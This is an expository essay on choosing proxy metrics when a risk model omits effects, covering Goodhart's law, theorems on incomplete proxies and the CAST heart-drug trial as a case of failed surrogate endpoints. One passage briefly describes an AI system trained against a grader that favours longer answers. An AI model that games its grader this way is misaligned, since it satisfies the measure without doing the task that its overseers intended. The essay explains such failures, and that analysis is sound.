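# Choosing proxy metrics when the risk model is known to be incomplete

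## What a proxy metric is and how an omitted effect can defeat it

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure, or set as a target, in place of the harm or benefit they care about (the target outcome). They use a proxy because the target outcome may take decades to appear, cost too much to observe, or be a disaster they want to prevent rather than wait to measure. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. A risk model links the proxy to the target outcome by giving an explicit account of how causes lead to harm, with a probability and a size for each step. No risk model covers everything, and an omitted effect is something that changes the target outcome but is missing from the model. Evaluators usually know that there are omitted effects without knowing what all of them are, and they still have to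 choose something to measure.

Step count is a familiar proxy for health, and it is among the opening examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth. Suppose a man of fifty wants to avoid a heart attack before he is seventy. He cannot observe this target outcome in time to act on it, so he buys a pedometer and aims for 10,000 steps a day. His risk model is that sitting still raises blood pressure, that high blood pressure damages the heart, and that every thousand steps lowers the danger by some amount. The model omits the effect of walking on his knees. If the walking ruins a knee and he spends his sixties in a chair, his heart will be worse off even though the pedometer was accurate every day, because neither the pedometer nor the model covered the damage to his knee.

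### Three kinds of doubt about a risk model

The man with the pedometer can doubt his model in more than one way, and what he should do depends on which kind of doubt he has. Engineers who model reactor accidents have had to define these kinds of doubt precisely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, defines them in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised in 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a large tree of equipment failures and operator errors from which analysts calculate how often to expect a serious accident at a plant.

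Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number in the model, such as the failure rate of a reactor pump or, for the walker, how much good a thousand steps do. Analysts put a probability distribution on the number and carry the spread through to the final result. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, where several approaches exist and none is clearly more correct. One of the NRC's examples is how the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave when cooling stops. The walker might wonder whether the benefit of steps keeps growing or levels off at 7,000. Analysts try the rival versions to check whether the answer changes, and occasionally give each version a weight. The NRC concedes that the distinction between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp, since a different parameter value can amount to a slightly different form.

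Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Some omissions are known. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its analysts may have left out ageing and poor organisation because they have no agreed method for them. An analyst can address a known omission by extending the model or by doing a bounding calculation, which means making a conservative assumption about the missing piece and showing that it still cannot matter much. Other omissions are failure modes that nobody has thought of. The NRC holds that no analysis can help with these, because there is nothing to analyse, so it relies on defence in depth (several layers of protection), safety margins, and monitoring of the plant's performance.

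The walker can't account for an omitted effect by widening his error bars. If he doubles the uncertainty on what a thousand steps are worth, his forecast becomes vaguer in both directions, but it is still a forecast about steps and blood pressure. Now suppose he has to choose between walking on concrete and walking on grass. The step count is the same on both, so the model gives both plans the same distribution of outcomes, however wide he makes it. Widening it can't give him a reason to choose grass, because the surface is not a variable in the model. Doubts about the model's parameters and form are different because they concern things already in the calculation, so they show up in the result if he states them honestly.

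He could sensibly add a catch-all term for everything he has forgotten, but its size has to come from outside the model, for example from the record of similar models or from plain caution. He is then setting a margin, which is a limit stricter than the model requires, to leave room for omitted effects. Or he could adopt a backstop, a second and simpler limit that applies whatever the main model implies, such as never walking on a sore joint two days in a row. Once somebody mentions knees, he can put them into the model and treat the doubt about them like any other, but he can't do this for omissions that nobody has mentioned.

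### Goodhart's law

An omitted effect can be harmless for years and then become important once somebody starts basing decisions on the proxy. This phenomenon takes its name from a case in monetary policy that Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968, describes in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). The International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Britain at the time, relied on a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people will hold at given incomes and interest rates. If the equation is stable, the quantity of money is a usable proxy for spending and therefore for inflation. The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether the equation was stable in Britain. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it was, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure, £M3, that included interest-bearing deposits.

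The Bank then used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank credit, which had been in force almost continuously since 1939. If the equation held, the Bank could restrain money growth with interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation had failed within a couple of years after Goodhart estimated it.

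Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They offered interest so much better than before that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. This competition was an omitted effect. Data from the years of credit control could hardly have shown how large it would be, because the controls had held it down.

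The equation for M1, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed stable through 1973. In other developed countries too, the definition of money that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its indicator. Goodhart made a joke of this at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997, as Goodhart acknowledges in a note reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He adds there that each country had tended to choose whichever aggregate had the most stable record up to then, which slightly weakens the original evidence. The best record out of several is partly due to luck, so the chosen aggregate would probably have done a little worse afterwards even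 if nobody had used it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls that kind of disappointment regressional and lists it as one of four mechanisms. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects the most favourable noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. In the extremal variant, selection carries the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in storms stronger than it was designed for. In the causal variant, somebody intervenes in a way that changes the measure without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of an AI system trained against an automatic grader that has learned to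 favour longer answers. Long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The adversarial variant requires other people with goals of their own, like the villagers in colonial India who, so the story goes, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Pushing too hard on a proxy may only waste effort, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. Harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not very rare. This is discouraging for safety, because an omitted effect that is usually negligible but occasionally enormous creates this kind of discrepancy.

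### A theorem about incomplete proxies

Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, and people have made a great deal of progress by pursuing imperfect measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks for conditions under which an incomplete proxy is certain to cause harm. The paper considers a designer who gives an AI system a partial description of what people want, but the mathematics applies to anything that raises a score when resources are limited.

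In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person prefers more of each, other things equal. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so a single constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person cannot write down everything they value, so they give an optimiser a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The optimiser changes the world step by step, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model places no other restriction on the route.

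The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If the process settled with an omitted attribute above its floor, lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared resource without changing the score, because the proxy does not depend on it. Spending the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy would then raise the score, so the score was not at its maximum and the process had not settled.

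This does not yet show that anyone is worse off. The second theorem does, under two conditions. The first is compactness, which requires that for any chosen level of value, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The second condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If both hold, pursuing any incomplete proxy to the limit ends at or below the chosen level of value. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

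In well-behaved cases, diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the value gained from an extra unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that total value and total resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the resource needed per unit increase in any attribute never gets close to zero.

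Two attributes, x and y, are enough to illustrate the theorem. Suppose the value of a state is ln x + ln y, x + y is at most 10, and the proxy is x alone.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the start | 2 | 1.39 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 3.04 |
| (9.58, 0.42) | 9.58 | 1.39 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | about 0 |

The start leaves six units of the resource unused, so x can grow at first without reducing y. At (7, 3) both attributes are higher than at the start, and value is close to its maximum, which is 3.22 at (5, 5). (The proxy neither rewards nor penalizes raising y to 3.) After that the resource is fully used, and every further unit of x has to come out of y. The last 2.9 units of x add 0.35 to value, but the resulting loss of y subtracts 3.40, which leaves value lower than it was at the start.

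Anyone who watches only the proxy sees it go from 2 to 7 to 9.9, which looks like steady progress. A validation study tests whether changes in a proxy predict changes in the target outcome, and one covering the move from (2, 2) to (7, 3) would have found that they do. Checking halfway would not have helped much, because the proxy works under moderate pressure but fails under strong pressure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a curve of the same shape in a toy model of a content feed. The feed's designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually becomes a loss whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

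Neth distinguishes the proxies discussed so far, which omit relevant attributes, from those that include every relevant attribute but weight them wrongly, for instance by adding up two features equally when one matters far more. (Investors make a similar simplification when they split their money equally between assets.) The theorem does not cover wrongly weighted proxies, and the example suggests that they can be much safer. Suppose the proxy is 3 ln x + ln y, which gives x three times the weight it should have. Maximising it leads to (7.5, 2.5), with a value of 2.93, which is below the maximum of 3.22 but more than double the starting value. The weight on x has to be wrong by a factor of about 23 before maximising the proxy leaves the value lower than it was at the start. This is because a wrongly weighted proxy still falls with each loss of y, which a proxy that omits y does not.

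However, the 3-to-1 proxy does well partly because it keeps the logarithms, so a loss of y matters more when little of it is left. A plain sum, x + y, also includes both attributes, but it gives every state on the limit a score of 10, including both (5, 5) and (9.9, 0.1). Including every attribute therefore gives real protection only if the proxy also heavily penalizes reducing any one of them toward zero.

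### When maximising a proxy does not end badly

Neth (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) accepts the first theorem but argues, on two grounds, that compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail.

First, the guarantee depends on the floor. In the example above, if y cannot fall below 0.5, the push ends at (9.5, 0.5) with a value of 1.56, which is better than the start. The break-even floor is about 0.42. In Neth's own illustration, value is the sum x + y, 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. Pushing x as far as possible ends near (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. That is a small improvement for someone who began at (2, 2), with a value of 4, but a serious loss for someone who began at (3, 3), with a value of 6, even though the proxy and the end state are the same in both cases.

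The second complaint is that compactness rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Neth applies a function to x + y that maps every number into the range between 0 and 1 and keeps the ranking of states the same. The new measure violates compactness, but maximising x still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than staying at (3, 3). The proxy's failure therefore doesn't depend on outcomes being able to get worse without limit.

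The second complaint seems right. The first is more a limit on the theorem than an objection to it, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the condition about floors themselves. Anyone applying the result should still keep that limit in mind, since "arbitrarily costly" applies only if things can get that bad.

Neth offers two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, some omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their floors, so it never reaches a best state, though it may still be better than doing nothing. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Neth's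 example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the omitted feature will fall to its minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this is bad. Even so, it is the more useful of the two analyses for someone choosing a metric, because it replaces a question about topology with one that a person can try to answer. That question is whether losing all of the unmeasured feature would outweigh any possible gain on the measured one. The department head can answer it. If nobody has identified the omission, we have only Neth's general presumption that the world as it stands is at least somewhat balanced,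 and that people who can't measure everything of value shouldn't change it radically.

Neth defines two losses from using a bad proxy. The ideal loss is the best achievable value minus the value at the state where the proxy peaks. The actual loss is today's value minus the value at that state. In the worked example, a floor of 0.1 on y gives an ideal loss of 3.23 and an actual loss of 1.40. A floor of 0.5 gives an ideal loss of 1.66 and an actual loss of −0.17, which is a small gain. Better measurement is worth paying for if discovering and pursuing what really matters costs less than the ideal loss.

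This result depends heavily on scarcity. The optimiser lowers the omitted attribute because doing so frees resources it can use to raise the proxy. If the attribute drew on no shared resource, the optimiser would gain nothing by lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably built proxy and true value rise together. They add that it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that one cannot list.

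Whether an omission does harm also depends on diminishing returns. Neth gives an example without them, in which value is x + 2y, x + y cannot exceed 5 and the proxy is y. Omitting x is harmless here because a unit of y always adds twice as much value as a unit of x, so the state that maximises the proxy also maximises value.

Both papers also assume that the optimiser keeps pursuing the same proxy indefinitely. Their results concern the long run, and neither paper gives a speed, so an evaluator who applies mild pressure, or who reads a metric without optimising for it, might never reach the region where the proxy fails. The obvious remedy is to stop or switch proxies in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which a person keeps updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and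 moves slowly compared with the person's checks. Neth objects that one would have to measure how much each attribute matters in each state, and that people who could do that would not need a proxy. His less demanding suggestion is to maximise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one.

That requires knowing only whether the target outcome is improving or worsening, but even this can be hard to tell. The damage may arrive late or have some other cause, as Neth points out. If the target outcome is a rare catastrophe, there may be no visible decline to react to before it happens.

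A proxy can also fail when no one is optimising for it and nothing is scarce. An action may improve the proxy but also change the target outcome by a route missing from the risk model. In a large trial, for example, heart drugs calmed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate. The total change in the outcome is the part that runs through the proxy plus the part that does not, and measuring the proxy more precisely reveals nothing about the second part. The knee in the walking example is an omission of this kind.

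How far any of this applies to real disasters is an open question. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that the main papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, do not address which models would be informative about the law's most extreme form. Neth describes his own model as only a proxy for what he wants to understand. Although the theory does not determine which proxy to pick, it does give an evaluator three things to check: what competes with the proxy for resources, how far the unmeasured things could fall, and how hard anyone is optimizing the proxy.

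We can compare past cases in which people had to choose a proxy by asking four questions. What did people think the risk model omitted, both at the time and afterwards? Which proxy did they choose, and did they only monitor it or also try to change it? How did they judge the proxy? They could validate it against the target outcome, but people have also settled for a good fit to old data, as the Bank of England did in 1970, or for a number that is cheap to collect and hard to fake. Finally, what happened to the target outcome, if anyone could observe it?

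## Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug researchers can often answer the last of these questions, because many patients recover, relapse or die within a few years and researchers record these outcomes. The target outcome in a drug trial is a clinical endpoint, a measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is the proxy metric that researchers measure in its place, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, or tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Doctors have relied on some good surrogates, but relying on others has led to patients' deaths. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have worked on ways to tell them apart.

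### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. These extra beats, called ventricular premature beats, start in the lower chambers of the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the physical explanation for this link. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and extra beats can then degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden deaths.

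This inference was reasonable. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) point out in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that earlier research had found that extra beats and weak pumping each predicted death independently of the other. The beats therefore seemed to be more than a sign of a weak heart. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for these drugs. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and research official, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many of his colleagues thought the drugs so obviously worked that a trial would be unethical.

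The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started with a pilot study in 1982. According to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, the study compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, partly to test whether a drug could safely suppress extra beats for a year. It could measure the drugs' effect on extra beats, the proxy, but was too small to show whether any of the drugs changed the death rate.

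The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test the second step. It enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, had six or more extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while wearing a portable heart monitor. By 30 March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 percent), and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients whose proxy had already responded to treatment, the conditions most favorable to the hypothesis.

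In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (relative risk 2.5, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final report by Echt and colleagues covers slightly more patients and breaks the deaths down by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
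|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Among the treated patients, 8.3 percent died, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. Most of the excess deaths were due to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Some were due to other heart problems, mostly a new heart attack followed by shock.

Closer monitoring of side effects would not have given much warning. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, angina, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or non-lethal arrhythmias. The heart monitor would also have shown that the drugs were working.

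The trial continued as CAST-II with moricizine alone. The investigators looked for patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias and added a placebo group to the early dose-finding phase, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. They stopped this trial early too, because moricizine raised cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and was unlikely to show a benefit later. In the long-term phase, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

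### What the model of extra beats had omitted

Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that they did not know how the drugs killed people. Two later explanations fit together fairly well.

The first concerns the timing of extra beats. The drugs block sodium channels, the pores that let in the electric current at the start of each beat. After a beat, heart tissue needs time to recover before it can conduct again. If an extra beat arrives when the tissue has recovered on one side but not the other, the signal travels in only one direction. It can then loop round and keep circulating, which can be fatal. In *Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade*, Starmer, Lastra and colleagues (1991) simulated this in a strand of heart cells. Without a drug, the window in which an extra beat could start such a loop opened 338 milliseconds after the last regular beat and lasted 6 milliseconds. With a drug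 that detached slowly from the channels, the window opened at 341 milliseconds and lasted 38 milliseconds.

Because the window opens later, the tissue stays unresponsive to extra beats for longer, which is the benefit, but because the window is also wider, an extra beat that does get through is more likely to start a circuit. Both effects come from the same blocked channels, so a drug that scores better on the proxy is also more dangerous in a way that the proxy does not measure.

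The second explanation is that the drugs interact with ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, used the CAST data to record which came first for each patient: cardiac death or arrest, new or worsening angina, or a non-fatal heart attack. The totals were almost the same, 131 in the treated group and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events in the treated group were fatal, against 17 on placebo. The drugs seem to have turned episodes that people would have survived into deaths. Experiments on dogs support this explanation. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide provoked arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at about a twentieth of the concentration needed in dogs with healed hearts, and that this lower concentration was within the range doctors aim for in patients.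 Starmer and colleagues also found that the window widened, even without a drug, when they changed the cells' resting voltage to imitate ischaemia.

Neither account is complete. Moricizine detaches from the channels in about a second, whereas encainide and flecainide take 15 to 20 seconds, so the simulation implies that moricizine should be much safer. Yet it killed patients in the first two weeks. The CAST investigators could show that the drugs were harmful without settling the mechanism because they counted deaths, and a death count includes deaths from mechanisms nobody has thought of.

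### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate value improves the outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. A small invented example shows how all three can be true. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and each patient has either few extra heartbeats or many.

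| Group | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, quiet heart | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Placebo, noisy heart | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| **Placebo, total** | 1,000 | 4.4% | 44 |
| Drug, quiet heart | 800 | 6% | 48 |
| Drug, noisy heart | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| **Drug, total** | 1,000 | 7.8% | 78 |

Thirty-four more people die with the drug than without it, even though it raises the share of patients with quiet hearts from 20 to 80 percent. In both groups, a patient with a noisy heart is two and a half times as likely to die as one with a quiet heart. Someone who knew only that the drug made quiet hearts more common and that patients with quiet hearts died less often would expect it to save lives.

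The 34 extra deaths are the net result of two effects. If the drug affected only the marker, the death rates at the marker's two levels would stay at 2 and 5 percent, and the treated group would have 16 + 10 = 26 deaths, 18 fewer than on placebo. But the drug also triples the risk of death at each level, which raises the total from 26 to 78. It therefore prevents 18 deaths through its effect on the proxy but causes 52 in other ways. Even a study of a million untreated patients would miss the tripling, because it happens only to people who take the drug.

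In this example, suppressing the beats helps patients. If instead healthier people simply have fewer of them, the marker still predicts survival well, but suppressing the beats saves nobody, and no benefit offsets any harm from the drug.

### How statisticians test a surrogate

In 1989, the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out in their review of the field. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let T be the time of death, S the history of the surrogate, Z the treatment, and λ the death rate at time t among people still alive. The main criterion is

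λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Among patients with the same surrogate value, the risk of death should not depend on which treatment they received. The surrogate must also help predict death, so the risk of death at time t given the surrogate, λ(t | S), must differ from the risk without that information, λ(t). Prentice added a third condition, that any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of death.

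The example above fails the main criterion. Among patients with quiet hearts, 6 percent die on the drug and 2 percent on placebo, so the treatment still matters after we account for the surrogate. The criterion describes what went wrong well, but it is much less useful for choosing a surrogate in advance. To check it for a new drug, researchers need to know how many people die on that drug, and if they know this they no longer need the surrogate.

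It is also very strict, since few treatments work entirely through one measurable quantity. A natural way to relax it is to ask what proportion of the treatment's effect runs through the surrogate, from 0 to 100 percent. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, report that this proportion has been hard to estimate, and that the causal methods for doing so need assumptions that nobody can test. (In the example it comes out at minus 53 percent, because the two routes pull in opposite directions.)

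Buyse and colleagues instead separate two kinds of association that are easy to confuse. Individual-level association describes whether patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. Researchers can estimate it from any group of patients, with or without a randomised trial. Trial-level association describes whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and estimating it requires many randomised trials that measured both.

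A surrogate endpoint can predict patients' outcomes but still poorly predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. In breast cancer, one such endpoint is pathological complete response, which means that the pathologist finds no invasive cancer left after drug treatment given before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had this response suffered relapse, death or similar events at less than half the rate of those who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on those later events.

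A surrogate may fail to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome because the treatment also affects the outcome directly, for example through lethal toxicity, as in CAST. Another possible reason is confounding. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, which produces a correlation even if neither affects the other, and researchers can adjust only for the causes they know about. A third, which Buyse and colleagues think is arguably the most important, is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to women whose cancer has not disappeared, they may close the survival gap between the trial's two arms, making the surrogate look useless even if it was on the causal path.

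To measure trial-level association, statisticians treat each past trial as one data point. Call the treatment's estimated effect on the surrogate in trial i αᵢ, and its estimated effect on the true outcome βᵢ. They then fit a line through the points:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + εᵢ

The slope γ₁ says how much benefit has gone with each unit of improvement in the surrogate, and εᵢ is whatever the line misses in trial i. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for:

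R² = 1 − Var(ε) / Var(β)

An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means that it is no help at all. (Technology companies can fit much the same line to their past experiments when they choose a short-term metric.)

This regression handles omitted effects better than the other methods. If a drug harms people by a route outside the model, the harm shows up in βᵢ even if nobody knows the route, because βᵢ comes from counting actual deaths or relapses. The drug becomes a point far below the line, and the R² falls. However, the regression captures omitted effects only for drugs that researchers have already tested against the real outcome.

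How high R² needs to be is not obvious. Germany's health technology institute has used fixed cut-offs, though Weir and Taylor think context must matter too. They describe an alternative, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let us conclude the treatment also improves the outcome. Suppose past trials give γ₀ = 0 and γ₁ = 0.5, so a drug that cuts relapses by 20 percent should cut deaths by 10 percent, with a 95 percent prediction interval of 8 percentage points either way. A new drug has to cut relapses by more than 16 percent before the whole interval lies above zero, so the threshold is 16 percent. If the interval were 20 points either way, the threshold would be 40 percent. The surrogate could then be correct on average and still be useless, if no drug in the field has that large an effect.

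### How well the surrogates in use have held up

About 60 percent of new drugs approved in the United States over the past twenty years relied on surrogates, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a 2026 task force report from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of the surrogates it accepts. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) took 37 surrogates from that table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They looked for published meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on patients.

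The review found no meta-analyses for 22 of the 37 surrogates. For the other 15, it found 54 meta-analyses, which examined 109 pairings of a surrogate with a clinical outcome. They reported a correlation or an R² for only 59 of the pairings, and only 10 of those 59 had at least one result that met the review's standard for a strong association (a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72).

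This doesn't show that the 22 surrogates are bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports FDA officials' reply that they also consider biological mechanisms, epidemiology and the agency's own unpublished analyses of trial data. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check because the published tables don't show what evidence the agency used for each surrogate or how the agency weighed it.

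Heart medicine has a longer record of follow-up, but it is also patchy. In *Two Decades of Cardiovascular Trials With Primary Surrogate Endpoints*, Bikdeli, Punnanithinont and colleagues (2017) found 220 trials in three leading journals between 1990 and 2011 with a surrogate as their main measure. The treatment succeeded on that measure in 157 of them. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Manufacturer reports that only 59 led to a later trial that measured clinical outcomes, and that the study found a disconnect between the surrogate results and the clinical ones. Researchers probably don't choose which treatments to follow up at random, so even good agreement among the 59 would be weak evidence about the rest.

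Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome also tend to overstate the treatment's benefit, by more than 40 percent on average, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

Statistical methods for validating surrogates already exist. The ISPOR task force recommends meta-analyses that treat the effects on the surrogate and the final outcome as uncertain estimates and allow for the correlation between them within each trial. If data are scarce, it suggests borrowing information from related treatments or diseases. But it found that few company submissions to the agencies that decide whether to pay for a drug contain a rigorous validation of the surrogate. Validation needs several large trials, which often do not exist yet, especially for rare diseases.

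Even in colorectal cancer, one of the better-studied areas, results vary a great deal between surrogates. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) collects 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. In patients whose tumours had been surgically removed, disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) had a median R² of 0.92. In patients whose cancer had spread, the median was 0.55 for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. All three sound like sensible stand-ins for living longer, and it would have been hard to guess from the biology alone that the first was so much better than the last.

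### The case for using them anyway

A good surrogate can save years. In HER2-positive early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6 years for the disease to return in or kill 20 percent of patients, but 13 years for 20 percent to die. Disease-free survival has a trial-level R² of 0.85 across 8 trials and 21,480 patients, and using it might halve the wait for a trial's results. Earlier results matter to patients who would otherwise die during those extra years.

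Surrogate endpoints also affect which drugs get developed. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants faster trials, estimates that each additional year of a trial costs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the company's patent is running down. It cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92 percent of blood cancer approvals and 53 percent of solid tumour approvals, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. Surrogates can't explain the whole gap, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in many other ways. The study estimates that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

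This is also why companies might push for weak surrogates. A surrogate attracts money because it gives results quickly, even if it doesn't predict survival.

Some surrogates are well supported by evidence. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* notes that across 123 trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in systolic blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. That effort began in 2013 and needed no new trials, because researchers had been measuring bone density for decades. A new marker without such a record could take far longer. The Institute for Progress complains that the FDA makes new surrogates pass a demanding test while old ones stay on its list by precedent.

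### Why a validated surrogate can fail for the next drug

Blood pressure is about as well validated as a surrogate can be, but relying on it has still misled people. Aliskiren lowered blood pressure but raised the risk of stroke in the ALTITUDE trial, according to *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*. The same source also lists rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered long-term blood sugar but raised the risk of heart attack, and sibutramine, which caused weight loss but raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

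These cases are compatible with the 123 trials, because a regression across past drugs describes only how those drugs behaved, including their side effects. A new drug that works by a different mechanism can have a different direct effect on survival, which the old data don't capture. Doctors and regulators can reasonably trust a surrogate more for another drug of a familiar type than for the first of a new type, though they often most want a quick answer for the new type.

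The relationship can also change while the drugs stay the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival had an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials from the period when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only second-line treatment. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the fall with the arrival of other effective treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed. Survival then depended more on what happened after progression, so delaying progression by some months had a less predictable effect on when patients died. The Institute for Progress still describes this surrogate as highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer, which fits the older R² of 0.98 but not the later 0.46 or the median of 0.55 in the 2026 review.

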